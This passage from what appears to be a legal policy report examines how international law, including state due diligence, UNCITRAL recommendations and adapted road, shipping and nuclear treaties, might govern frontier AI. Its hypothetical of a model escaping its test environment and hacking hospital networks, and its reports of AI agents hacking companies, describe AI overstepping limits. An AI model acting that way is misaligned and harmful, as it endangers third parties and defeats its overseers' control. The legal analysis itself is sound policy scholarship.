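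The cases give stronger support to a duty to regulate known dangers than to a duty to prevent extinction. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had killed 39 people, nearly two years after experts had warned the authorities in a report. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas would do to the Torres Strait Islands within 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and to private and family life, but not their right to life. The Committee has also explicitly endorsed precaution, but in connection with environmental damage. A court would have a stronger basis for finding a breach if a government had ignored a specific warning, and for frontier AI such a warning would most likely come from a developer's own safety tests.

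### A state that hosts a frontier laboratory

Suppose a company trains frontier models in a country with no law on the subject. During a security test, one of its models gets out of the test environment and breaks into hospital networks in a neighbouring country. The government of the company's country did not order the test or know about it.

After OpenAI's agents carried out a hack in July 2026, the government could hardly call such an incident unforeseeable. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that Anthropic's models had hacked other companies too. Not knowing about the particular test would be a poor defence, because the ICJ held that diligence requires states to actively seek the information they need to assess a risk.

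The ICJ assesses the likelihood and seriousness of harm together, so a less likely harm can require as much care as a likely one if it would be much worse. A cyber intrusion that shut down hospitals would clearly be serious, while the theft of a few office files might not meet the threshold. A model that could help someone cause an epidemic would call for more care than either, even if misuse were improbable.

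A state's duty also depends on its capacity. In its 2001 commentary on draft articles about transboundary harm, the International Law Commission wrote that the care expected of a state with a well-developed economy and highly evolved institutions differs from that expected of others. The ICJ relied on this passage. The United States and China could not claim that they lack the means. A poorer country that only hosts a data centre would owe less, although its duty would grow with its capacity.

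The ICJ's list of what diligence involves suggests what the host government should have done:

- It should have passed legislation that covers private developers and given an agency the power to enforce it. A voluntary pledge by the company would not replace this.
- It should have required an assessment of the risks before the test. The ICJ leaves the content of an environmental assessment largely to each state, which must take account of the size of the project and its likely effects.
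- It should have insisted on safeguards that were readily available, such as cutting the test environment off from the internet.
- It should have taken current standards into account, including non-binding ones. Technical guidance on AI could acquire some legal force in this way, without any state ratifying it.
- If it knew that planned work created a risk of significant harm abroad, it should have notified and consulted the states concerned.

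If the government had done all this and the model had escaped anyway, it would probably have met its duty. It would not have to pay regardless of fault, since the ICJ declined to treat the polluter-pays principle as part of the law between states. This is a serious limitation for a risk that might be irreversible. But the duty applies to risky activities before any harm occurs, so in principle it covers training and internal use, which the weapons treaties do not reach. A state could argue, however, that testing and supervision were enough, and a court would have few grounds for insisting on a pause.

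### Where AI differs from greenhouse gases

The ICJ's climate opinion concerns damage to the environment, which does not include a hacked hospital. A pathogen that spread across a border would fit the rule better. For the hospital, the neighbouring state would have to rely on the broader principle in *Corfu Channel*, which requires that the host state knew of the activity and that the act violated the neighbour's rights. Governments disagree about when a computer intrusion violates another state's rights. The right to life avoids this difficulty because it protects patients directly, but it covers only people to whom the host state owes human rights duties.

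The likelihood of the worst outcomes is also in dispute. The ICJ relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the participants in the case agreed were the best available science. Governments have no equally accepted account of how likely developers are to lose control of an AI system with catastrophic results. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis answer that governments should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is not.

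Druzin and colleagues reply that proof may come too late to be useful. They add that Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their argument gives governments a good reason to act, but it does not show that the law already requires them to. The ICJ justified its stringent standard by the certainty of the climate risk, so that standard probably does not apply to the risk of extinction from AI. Ordinary diligence requires less certainty, and the evidence on hacking by AI agents is already strong.

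The fact that AI developers are private is less of an obstacle to applying these duties than it seems. Before the ICJ, some states argued that they are not responsible for the emissions of private companies. The Court replied that the emissions need not be attributed to the state, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the companies. The same reasoning answers Dias's concern that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state.

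Causation matters when an injured state claims reparation, because the state must then show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure to regulate and the damage. The ICJ thought this possible even for climate change, where the link is more tenuous than for local pollution, and held that a state is not excused merely because the damage has several causes. *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*, a summary by the law firm Fietta, notes that the law of the sea tribunal also acknowledged that causation is difficult to establish.

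Causation may sometimes be easier to prove for AI than for climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases and they mix in the atmosphere, whereas investigators may be able to use computer logs to trace an intrusion to one model, one company and one host state. Causation would be much harder to prove if a criminal abroad used a model with published weights, because investigators might never learn which model was used, and the criminal's own decision would come between the state's failure and the harm.

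Some recent scholars of state responsibility doubt that its rules can handle problems of this kind. In *State Responsibility in Crisis*, the introduction to a symposium on the blog Völkerrechtsblog, Allinson (2026) argues that the rules assume identifiable actors, discrete wrongful acts and familiar causes, and mentions AI-supported systems in armed conflict among the things that do not fit. Friškovec (2026), in *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, closes the symposium by reporting that some contributors were more optimistic than others. Several focused on the vagueness of states' duties, which is also the main weakness of due diligence as a rule for AI.

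National law is also unsettled. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the models. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can deal with many of the agents' mistakes, but that loss of control raises harder questions. These gaps could count against a host state, because diligence requires it to pass and enforce laws. If its law made nobody answerable for a runaway agent, the state would struggle to show that it had regulated the risk.

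### Who could enforce the duty

An injured state would need a court with jurisdiction, and the ICJ normally has none over the United States or China. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights bodies because many can already hear complaints, but this is little use against the countries that matter most. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not allow individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it.

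The European Court of Human Rights has jurisdiction over Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and France, where the AI company Mistral is based, but people harmed in other countries would have trouble bringing a case before it. On the day of the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, the Court unanimously rejected a climate complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other states, because the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' wider view of cross-border harm, but the United States does not accept that court's jurisdiction.

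Governments can also ignore international courts. The ITLOS and ICJ opinions are advisory, although the law firm Simmons & Simmons' briefing *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the ICJ's as authoritative guidance on existing duties. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment binds Switzerland, yet in June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The United States and China could more easily dismiss an advisory opinion on AI.

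If customary law already requires states to supervise dangerous AI development, that duty binds the United States and China even if they reject an advisory opinion confirming it. Other governments could cite the opinion in negotiations, and national courts could use it in cases against their own authorities.

The General Assembly could put a question about AI to the ICJ, as it did about climate change, and no state could veto the request. The climate opinion took nearly 28 months and the ITLOS opinion 17, which is quicker than most treaties but slow compared with AI development. The judges would also have less law and scientific evidence to draw on than in the climate case, where they had three treaties and decades of IPCC reports. They might say only that the duty applies and that its content depends on the circumstances. If they found the evidence of catastrophic risk too uncertain, governments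 that oppose regulation would cite the opinion for years.

A favourable opinion might help bring about a new treaty. The ICJ held that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. They need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action. If judges recognised a similar duty for AI, a government that refused even to discuss common safeguards could breach existing law, though it could still reject any particular limit on training.

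## UNCITRAL's record of updating a treaty by recommendation

Courts issued the climate rulings, but in commercial law governments have updated an old treaty themselves, through the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). In 2006 and again in July 2026, UNCITRAL recommended how judges should read a 1958 treaty now that companies do business electronically. It has also written a new treaty and several model statutes on closely related problems, so the three methods can be compared.

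UNCITRAL has 70 member states, which the UN General Assembly elects, and it drafts treaties, model laws and guidance on trade. When the Assembly founded UNCITRAL in December 1966, it also gave the commission the task of promoting "a uniform interpretation and application of international conventions" in that field.

### The trouble with "in writing"

Companies that trade across borders often agree to take their disputes to private arbitrators, because neither side wants to appear before the other's home courts. The 1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards, usually called the New York Convention, requires courts in its member states to send parties to arbitration if they agreed to it. Courts must also enforce awards made in other countries, with a short list of exceptions. The convention had 172 parties in February 2025, according to UNCITRAL's *Report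 of Working Group II (Dispute Settlement)* (2025).

The duty to respect an agreement to arbitrate applies only if the agreement is "in writing". Under Article II(2), this term "shall include" a contract clause or separate agreement that the parties signed, or that appears in "an exchange of letters or telegrams". By the 1990s traders were also making contracts by email, and a buyer might accept a seller's written terms over the telephone.

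National courts disagreed about what Article II(2) required. UNCITRAL's *Draft declaration regarding the interpretation of article II, paragraph (2)* (2006), a note by its secretariat, lists conflicting decisions on what counts as a signature, what counts as an exchange of letters, and whether a clause inside a contract needs a signature. Among American appeals courts, the Fifth Circuit held in 1994 that such a clause did not need one, but the Second Circuit held in 1999 that it did, partly because of a comma in the English text.

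Differences between the treaty's five official language versions added to the confusion. In English, "include" seems to introduce examples, but in some of the other versions the list reads as complete. A company could therefore hold an arbitration agreement that courts would enforce in one country but not in another.

### Protocol, declaration or recommendation

UNCITRAL made the problem a priority in 1999 and gave it to Working Group II, a committee of all its member states. The group took it up at five sessions between March 2000 and January 2006. It considered these options:

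- a protocol amending Article II(2) for the states that ratified it;
- a declaration, resolution or statement on how to interpret the article;
- encouragement for judges to read the article in light of UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration, as some already did;
- practice guidelines.

Most delegates considered a protocol "essentially impractical". States would need years to ratify it, and in the meantime judges, who already disagreed about the old text, would have to work with a new one as well. But a declaration would not be binding in international law, and some delegates doubted that it would solve the practical problem. In 2002 the group still could not choose between the two.

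Delegates also had to decide how much they could achieve by interpretation. A 2002 draft would have had courts read "agreement in writing" using a new definition that UNCITRAL was preparing for its model law, under which an oral agreement that referred to written terms would be valid. Many legal systems understood Article II(2) to exclude such agreements, and some delegates thought it inappropriate to declare that the old words now had the new meaning. The group settled for the much narrower claim that the list in Article II(2) is not complete, and left judges to decide what else qualifies.

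When the full commission met in the summer of 2006, the text was still titled a "declaration". Someone asked whether UNCITRAL could properly issue a declaration on a multilateral treaty. UNCITRAL answered that its mandate allowed it to offer persuasive but non-binding guidance. It did not want to interfere with the right of parties to the New York Convention to issue binding declarations, which readers might confuse with its own, so it changed the title to "recommendation".

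UNCITRAL adopted its *Recommendation regarding the interpretation of article II, paragraph 2, and article VII* on 7 July 2006. In the first of the two operative paragraphs, it recommends that Article II(2) "be applied recognizing that the circumstances described therein are not exhaustive". The second concerns Article VII(1), which lets a party seeking to enforce an award rely on the enforcing country's own law if that law is more generous than the treaty. Article VII mentions only awards, but UNCITRAL recommended that courts apply it to arbitration agreements as well.

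On the same day, UNCITRAL revised Article 7 of its model arbitration law. A country that enacts the revised article can accept an agreement recorded in any form, or drop the writing requirement. If its courts also follow the second paragraph of the recommendation, a party can rely on that national law and avoid Article II(2). Delegates later called this combination a "friendly bridge". It worked because the treaty's drafters had allowed for more generous national laws in 1958.

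### What governments and courts did with it

The UN General Assembly (2006) adopted a resolution without a vote that December, asking the Secretary-General to make the recommendation generally known. In March 2008 UNCITRAL's secretariat asked governments what effect they expected the recommendation to have. Seven had replied by early May, when the New York Convention had more than 140 parties. Their answers appear in UNCITRAL's *Recommendation regarding the interpretation of article II, paragraph (2), and article VII* (2008).

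Australia, the Czech Republic and Germany welcomed the recommendation and reported that their law already met it. Australia cited a flexible ruling by its Federal Court in 2006. Malaysia found the recommendation acceptable as help for national judges. South Korea stressed that the recommendation neither amended nor supplemented the convention and would not bind Korea, but added that it could revise its own arbitration law after a national debate. It did so in 2016, relaxing its writing requirement along the lines of the model law.

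Iran wanted to add a condition requiring convincing evidence of the agreement. It also called UNCITRAL's second paragraph a "proposed amendment", the misunderstanding that the change of title was meant to prevent.

Serbia's government replied that its courts "have not taken notice" of the recommendation because nobody had yet translated it into Serbian. Yet in March 2007 an appeal court in Belgrade had upheld an agreement to arbitrate in Paris by applying Serbia's new arbitration statute instead of Article II. The form of the agreement was not in dispute, but the government took the ruling as a sign that Serbian judges would probably read Article VII as UNCITRAL recommended.

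Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a similar reading in 2010, when it let a party rely on more lenient national rules about the form of an arbitration agreement. The German government had already said in 2008 that this reading was consistent with the treaty, so it is hard to credit UNCITRAL with changing German law.

American courts were the least receptive to the recommendation. In *Yang v. Majestic Blue Fisheries* (2017), a case about a seaman who died when a fishing vessel sank, the Ninth Circuit declined to give the recommendation weight. The court held that a company that was neither a signatory nor a party to the arbitration agreement could not use the convention to compel arbitration.

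Three years later the US Supreme Court decided *GE Energy v. Outokumpu*, a dispute over faulty motors at an Alabama steel plant. It held that the convention does not prevent judges from applying national doctrines that let a company enforce an arbitration clause it never signed. The result fits the recommendation, but the justices based it mainly on the treaty's text and drafting history. They noted that the Court had not previously relied on UNCITRAL's recommendations to interpret a treaty, and cited the Ninth Circuit's refusal to do so.

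In these countries, the recommendation mostly confirmed what national law already allowed. Courts inclined to read the treaty strictly could easily set the recommendation aside because it was not binding.

### The treaty that came into force in 2013

While Working Group II debated the recommendation, another UNCITRAL working group was finishing a treaty that dealt with part of the same problem. The *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (the Electronic Communications Convention) gives electronic contracts and messages the same standing as paper ones. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 23 November 2005.

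Two principles do most of the work. Under the first, non-discrimination, a court may not deny legal effect to a communication only because it is electronic. Functional equivalence answers the next question, which is what an electronic document must do to satisfy a rule written for paper. The drafters identified the purpose of each paper formality and accepted an electronic method that serves it:

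- A requirement of writing ensures that people can consult the terms again, so an electronic text meets it if it remains accessible for later reference.
- A signature identifies a person and shows what that person intended, so a sufficiently reliable electronic method of doing both will serve.
- An original proves that nobody has altered the document, so an electronic version qualifies if there is reliable assurance of its integrity and it can be displayed.

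Under Article 20, the courts of a state that joins the Electronic Communications Convention must also apply these rules to electronic communications about contracts that fall under the New York Convention and five other named trade treaties. They must do the same under the state's other treaties unless it opts out. An email can therefore satisfy Article II(2) of the New York Convention as a matter of binding law, although the 1958 text stays the same.

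UNCITRAL listed the New York Convention even though delegates knew that doing so would split its parties. UNCITRAL's *Inclusion of a reference to the 1958 New York Convention* (2004) had warned that listing the older treaty would have the same effect as an amending protocol. Some states would be bound only by the original Convention, while others would have to read it subject to the new rules.

Ratification was slow. The convention entered into force for Singapore, Honduras and the Dominican Republic on 1 March 2013, more than seven years after its adoption. In June 2026 UNCITRAL's status table listed 21 parties, about an eighth as many as the New York Convention has. They include Russia, Iran, the Philippines and Thailand, but not the United States, Japan, Britain or any member of the European Union. China signed in 2006 but has not ratified.

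Two-thirds of the 21 parties joined in 2017 or later, and the number is still rising. Saudi Arabia's cabinet approved accession in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Convention Boosts Confidence in Saudi Arabia’s Cross-Border E-Commerce Transactions* (2026). But some have limited what they accepted. Russia, for example, applies the convention only when the parties to a contract have agreed that it applies.

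The same principles have spread much further through national legislation. More than eighty states have passed laws that follow UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which already contained non-discrimination and functional equivalence. A parliament can enact a model law when it chooses and change the wording, without waiting for other states. One argument at the working group's February 2025 session was that UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts also guide national courts in countries that have never adopted them. Slow ratification of the treaty therefore does not mean that states rejected its content.

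### The second recommendation, on electronic awards

The Electronic Communications Convention left one gap, which concerned arbitral awards. Under Article IV of the New York Convention, a winning party who wants a court to enforce an award must supply the "duly authenticated original award" or a certified copy. In 2004, UNCITRAL's secretariat noted that the new treaty's definition of an original seemed to cover the arbitration agreement but not the award itself. Twenty years later, arbitrators were still issuing most awards on paper. In a May 2024 United Nations document, the secretariat attributed this partly to national laws that require paper, or that people believe require it.

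That summer, after a proposal by Germany, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Spain on dispute resolution in the digital economy, UNCITRAL told Working Group II to work on electronic awards. Its secretariat sent out a questionnaire, which 29 states and five institutions had answered by July 2025. UNCITRAL's *Recognition and enforcement of electronic arbitral awards* (2025) summarised the results. There was too little case law to show how judges treat electronic awards, and practice varied widely, with some courts accepting electronic filing and others still insisting on paper.

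In February 2025 delegates in New York disagreed about whether UNCITRAL should recommend anything. Some thought that nothing in the New York Convention stopped a court from enforcing an electronic award, and feared that a recommendation would create a problem where none existed. Others pointed out that UNCITRAL's members and the convention's parties are different groups of states. Delegates also argued that UNCITRAL had been prudent to interpret a treaty only once before, in exceptional circumstances, and that a recommendation would not count as interpretive material under the Vienna Convention's rules. Supporters replied that UNCITRAL was the "guardian" of the New York Convention and had an express mandate to promote its uniform interpretation.

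Because of these doubts, delegates kept stressing the limits of what they were drafting. In February the group removed a reference to the Vienna Convention from the preamble, partly because it might confuse readers about whether the recommendation was binding. Some delegates wanted to avoid any wording that could make the recommendation look like a subsequent agreement between the parties. In July the secretariat wrote that a state that failed to follow the recommendation would not breach the convention.

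UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group II (Dispute Settlement)* (2025) records that when the group met again in Vienna in October 2025, it began by recalling that the recommendation would be non-binding and would not amend the convention. On those terms, states could accept the recommendation even if they could not yet handle electronic awards or disagreed about what the convention required.

The tradeoff was a weaker instrument. One view in February was that courts would not refer to guidance that merely encouraged them, and that the group would later have to consider a binding instrument.

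Delegates also narrowed the text over time. A February proposal would have had courts interpret the whole convention "in a technologically neutral manner". The July draft referred to awards in any form consistent with "modern commercial practices". In October delegates objected that "modern" was ambiguous and might exclude methods not yet in use. They instead approved a single sentence recommending that courts not refuse an award "on the sole ground that they are in electronic form". Judges will find this easy to apply, but it will not cover whatever replaces electronic documents.

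### Why the second paragraph disappeared

A second operative paragraph in the July draft applied functional equivalence to awards. An electronic award would count as an "original" under Article IV if there was reliable assurance that its content had kept its integrity since the arbitrators completed it, and a court could display it as intended. Supporters liked the paragraph because its language was well established in UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts.

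The main objection was that the paragraph could make enforcement harder. A party with a paper award does not have to provide "reliable assurance" that nobody has tampered with it, so a party with an electronic award might face an extra burden of proof. Delegates also asked who would give the assurance. An arbitral institution has a registrar who could vouch for a file, but many arbitrators work without an institution. Some delegates also noted that few states had joined the Electronic Communications Convention, one of the sources of the paragraph's wording.

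The group deleted the paragraph, which raised the question of whether the first paragraph was worth adopting on its own. Most delegates thought it was, because it gave clarity and supported enforcement. However, the report notes that non-discrimination presupposes existing rules on functional equivalence.

That assumption fails in countries without such rules. A judge there could accept that an award's electronic form is no reason to refuse it, and still refuse it because the party had not supplied an original. The recommendation gives no test for what counts as an electronic original. Working Group II had agreed on the principle but left the test to each country's law.

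UNCITRAL adopted the recommendation on 6 July 2026, two years after giving the working group its mandate (UNCITRAL, 2026). It revised the model arbitration law at the same session, as it had in 2006. An addition to the law, which the working group had approved in October, lets arbitrators issue an electronic award if the parties agree or if neither objects. A country that enacts this addition will have firmer law than the recommendation can offer. One delegation recorded a reservation, even though the addition does not require anyone to use electronic awards.

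### A statute for contracts made by machines

UNCITRAL took another route for AI systems that make contracts. In July 2024 it adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a draft statute that national parliaments can enact. According to the UN Information Service, it provides a framework for automation in international contracts, including through AI, "smart contracts" (contracts in the form of computer code) and transactions between machines. It was designed to supplement the electronic commerce laws many countries already had.

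The basic idea came from Article 12 of the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention, under which a contract does not lose its validity just because an automated system made it and no person reviewed what the system did. The model law also settles who is bound. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change that. An optional article makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user had not expected it.

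For example, a company's AI agent might order ten thousand machine parts when the company wanted ten. Under the default rule, the company is bound by the order. In a country that had enacted the optional article, the company could avoid being bound if it could not reasonably have foreseen the mistake and the supplier should have noticed it.

The model law gives a workable answer to one question about AI agents without deciding whether an agent has intentions or legal personality, but the answer applies only between the parties to a contract. If the same agent broke into a third company's network, the model law would not determine who must pay. It also does not regulate the developer of the underlying AI model.

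UNCITRAL returned to the subject at its 2026 session, held in New York from 29 June to 10 July. Observers from the International and Comparative Law Research Center, a Russian institute, reported in *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) that UNCITRAL told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and other expert bodies on model terms for automated contracting. Companies could copy these terms into their own agreements. The terms are softer than a model law because they need no legislation and bind only the companies that choose them.

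UNCITRAL's work on AI in dispute resolution is at an earlier stage. It held a colloquium on the subject and on remote hearings in February 2026, and in July it decided to continue its research on AI tools in arbitration, mediation and online platforms. It had not begun to draft rules on questions such as whether an arbitrator may rely on a model to write an award. The recommendation on electronic awards does not cover that question, since it concerns the form of the award and not who wrote it.

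The 2026 session also showed the limits of UNCITRAL's capacity. Members agreed that governments should talk early about decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on shared digital ledgers, because this could prevent national laws from diverging. But they postponed the work until the working groups had finished other digital projects.

### What carries over to frontier AI

States join the New York Convention so that courts will enforce arbitration agreements and awards, and the two recommendations removed an outdated formality that got in the way. Governments gave up nothing of value by following them, yet UNCITRAL needed seven years for the first and two for the second. By contrast, a government that reinterpreted an older treaty to restrain its own AI developers could lose ground to its rivals.

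Courts also make a great difference to whether such a recommendation works. When a judge refuses to enforce an arbitration agreement, the losing company finds out immediately and can appeal, and its lawyers will cite the recommendation if it helps. If a government neglected Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, few people could bring a claim, and the neglect might go unnoticed. The most promising subjects for a UNCITRAL-style recommendation are therefore those that reach ordinary courts anyway, such as contracts made by AI agents. Liability for damage the agents cause is another candidate, though it extends well beyond trade law.

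The 2006 recommendation dealt with formal requirements in arbitration, where no security interest was at stake. American judges ignored it even though following it would have required the United States to give up very little. For frontier AI, defence ministries and intelligence agencies would help decide what a government could accept, and a non-binding text would be easy for them to disregard.

The deleted paragraph is the most worrying precedent. UNCITRAL's members agreed that courts should not reject electronic awards for being electronic, but they would not commit to a standard for what makes one reliable, even though their own texts had contained such a standard for decades. Governments already largely accept that existing law applies to AI, but they have not settled on a standard for which tests a developer must run, what results are acceptable and who checks them. A recommendation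 like UNCITRAL's could leave all of that to national law.

The "friendly bridge" is more useful. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could pair a statement about AI with a model statute that requires developers to test for biological risks before release. Article IV lets each state choose its own measures, so a willing government could enact the statute at once, and countries with few specialists would not have to draft their own. If enough countries enacted it, their laws would also be evidence of how states understand the article.

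Article VII of the New York Convention let a company rely on a generous national law even if its opponent preferred the Convention's strict rule. The weapons treaties give nobody a comparable right against a reluctant government, so a model statute would have no effect in a country that hosts frontier developers but declines to enact it.

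## How road traffic, shipping and nuclear inspection rules were adapted

UNCITRAL took seven years to issue its first recommendation, on the paperwork of arbitration. Three other bodies have had to adapt older treaties to larger changes. Road safety officials faced self-driving cars, shipping officials faced vessels that may sail without a crew, and nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. Each body had to decide how much it could do under the existing text, and the dates on which it acted show how long interpretation and new text took.

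### A driver in every car

Two conventions set common traffic rules so that people can drive in one another's countries. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which has more than eighty parties, repeats both rules. The United States and Japan belong only to the 1949 convention, while most European countries have joined the 1968 one.

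By the early 2010s, manufacturers were selling cars that could brake or keep to a lane on their own. Lawyers disagreed about whether the person behind the wheel was still in control while the car did this. Five European governments, including those of Germany, France and Italy, proposed an amendment to the 1968 convention. The UN's road safety forum, a group of government officials who look after both conventions, agreed to it in March 2014. Under the amendment, a system that influences driving is compatible with the control rules if it meets international vehicle standards, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment took effect in March 2016, but it did not allow driverless cars.

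In 2015 the forum approved a matching amendment to the 1949 convention, but it never took effect because too few parties accepted it. That convention requires two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, so a government that does nothing makes it harder to pass. The 1968 convention treats silence as consent. An amendment passes unless more than a third of the parties reject it or ask for a conference within a year, and it does not bind those that do, according to *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021) in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series. No government objected to a later set of amendments that the UN circulated in August 2023, so they passed a year later, as the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024) records.

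The parties to the 1949 convention continued to rely on interpretation. In March 2016 the forum agreed that both conventions allowed tests of automated vehicles as long as someone, inside the vehicle or not, was ready and able to take control. Japan relied on this to allow remotely supervised trials on public roads. Since April 2023 its traffic law has allowed some vehicles to run with nobody at the wheel under a designated supervisor.

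The United States went further, with less discussion of the treaty. In February 2016 the federal road safety agency told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" under certain national vehicle standards. The agency was interpreting American rules, not the convention, but its reading shows how far officials were willing to stretch the word "driver". Several states passed their own laws on automated driving, and in 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service near Phoenix to the general public with no one at the wheel.

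All this probably does not amount to subsequent practice in the sense of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Most of the other parties to the 1949 convention have no driverless cars on their roads and had little reason to react to American ones, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think a driver is.

In September 2018 the forum adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles as guidance for the parties to both conventions. It recommends that automated driving systems prioritize road safety, obey traffic law, operate only in the conditions they were designed for, and bring the vehicle to a safe state when a journey cannot continue. The resolution is not binding and did not settle whether a car without a human driver complied with either convention.

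The parties to the 1968 convention settled that question by adding Article 34 bis. The UN circulated the article on 14 January 2021, and it entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Under the article, a vehicle satisfies the existing requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on operation. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) also includes the new definition of such a system as hardware and software that controls a vehicle on a sustained basis. The article applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so British approval of a driverless car does not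 oblige France to admit it.

Article 34 bis required little of governments. The UK government (2021), for example, expected to need no new legislation, only a minor change to the Highway Code. The technical rules the article refers to were harder to develop, and the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems only on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must make a documented case that their system is safe and show that they have a process for managing its risks, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

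New text also needs interpreting. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, record that a car industry representative pointed to a report from another UN group arguing that Article 34 bis could lead to undesirable outcomes. In 2021 the UN's transport officials set up a group of experts to draft a separate legal instrument on automated vehicles in traffic.

### Ships without a crew

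The main shipping treaties were written on the assumption that ships would have people on board. The 1972 collision regulations require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and other treaties give duties to the master, or captain. It was unclear whether a camera counted as sight, or whether a person at a screen on shore counted as the master.

In 2018 three committees of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, each began to review the treaties in its charge, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The reviewers considered four kinds of ship:

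- a ship whose crew use automated systems to help them;
- a ship that people elsewhere control, with a crew still on board;
- a ship that people elsewhere control, with nobody on board;
- a ship that makes its own decisions.

For each kind of autonomous ship, member states of the International Maritime Organization checked whether existing rules would prevent it from operating, needed clarification, or could stay as they were. They then chose among interpreting the rules, amending them, writing a new instrument and taking no action. Interpretation included using clauses that already let a government accept an equivalent arrangement.

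The committees reached sharply different conclusions. The Legal Committee, whose treaties cover matters such as liability for oil spills and the removal of wrecks, finished its review in July 2021. It concluded that these treaties could accommodate autonomous ships without major changes or a new instrument. Some could apply as they stood, and others might need an interpretation or a limited amendment.

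The Maritime Safety Committee had finished two months earlier and preferred a new instrument. The same questions kept arising across its treaties, which include the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). These included who counts as the master, whether a remote operator is a seafarer, and what rules should apply to a control centre on shore. The committee thought that settling them treaty by treaty would produce inconsistent answers and might confuse the rules for ordinary ships. It recommended a single code that would set goals for autonomous ships to meet. The third committee, which deals with port formalities, reported in 2022.

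The committees still needed interpretation to settle the role of the master, which mattered to all of them. In September 2022 their joint working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who can intervene when necessary but need not always be on board. In 2016 road safety officials had reached much the same conclusion about the driver of a test vehicle.

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the new code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. It currently covers only cargo ships, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, analyses an advanced draft and notes that the draft applies to remotely operated and autonomous ships even when they carry a crew.

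At its December 2026 session, the committee was due to start planning a trial period for governments and shipowners to gain experience with the code. Work on a mandatory version is to begin in 2028. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives a deadline of 1 July 2030 for adopting it and an effective date of 1 January 2032, through amendments to SOLAS. That would be fourteen years after the review began. gCaptain nevertheless calls the timetable compressed, since regulatory change in the industry has usually taken decades.

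The mandatory code is due to enter into force eighteen months after its planned adoption, the same time Article 34 bis took after the UN circulated it. SOLAS also treats silence as consent to amendments of its technical rules, unless more than a third of the parties object, or states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Almost all the delay comes from the years governments spend agreeing on a text, and ratification adds very little.

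At the same session in May 2026, the committee approved draft amendments that would write ten years of "unified interpretations" into the IMO's code for gas carriers, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a briefing from a company that certifies ships. In these interpretations, governments had agreed how to apply particular rules. They used the interpretations in practice before turning them into text, an order that suits technical rules with few political consequences.

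### Inspectors who could only check what states declared

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each state party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that the agency can verify that the state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These agreements follow a model from the early 1970s, in which the state declares its material and facilities and inspectors check the declaration. On routine visits, they do so mainly at agreed "strategic points" inside the facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb, partly at a site they visited regularly.

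The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors began by interpreting existing safeguards agreements. In February 1992 it affirmed that inspectors must verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, including by looking for undeclared material. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) describes this as confirming a right and an obligation that the agreements already contained.

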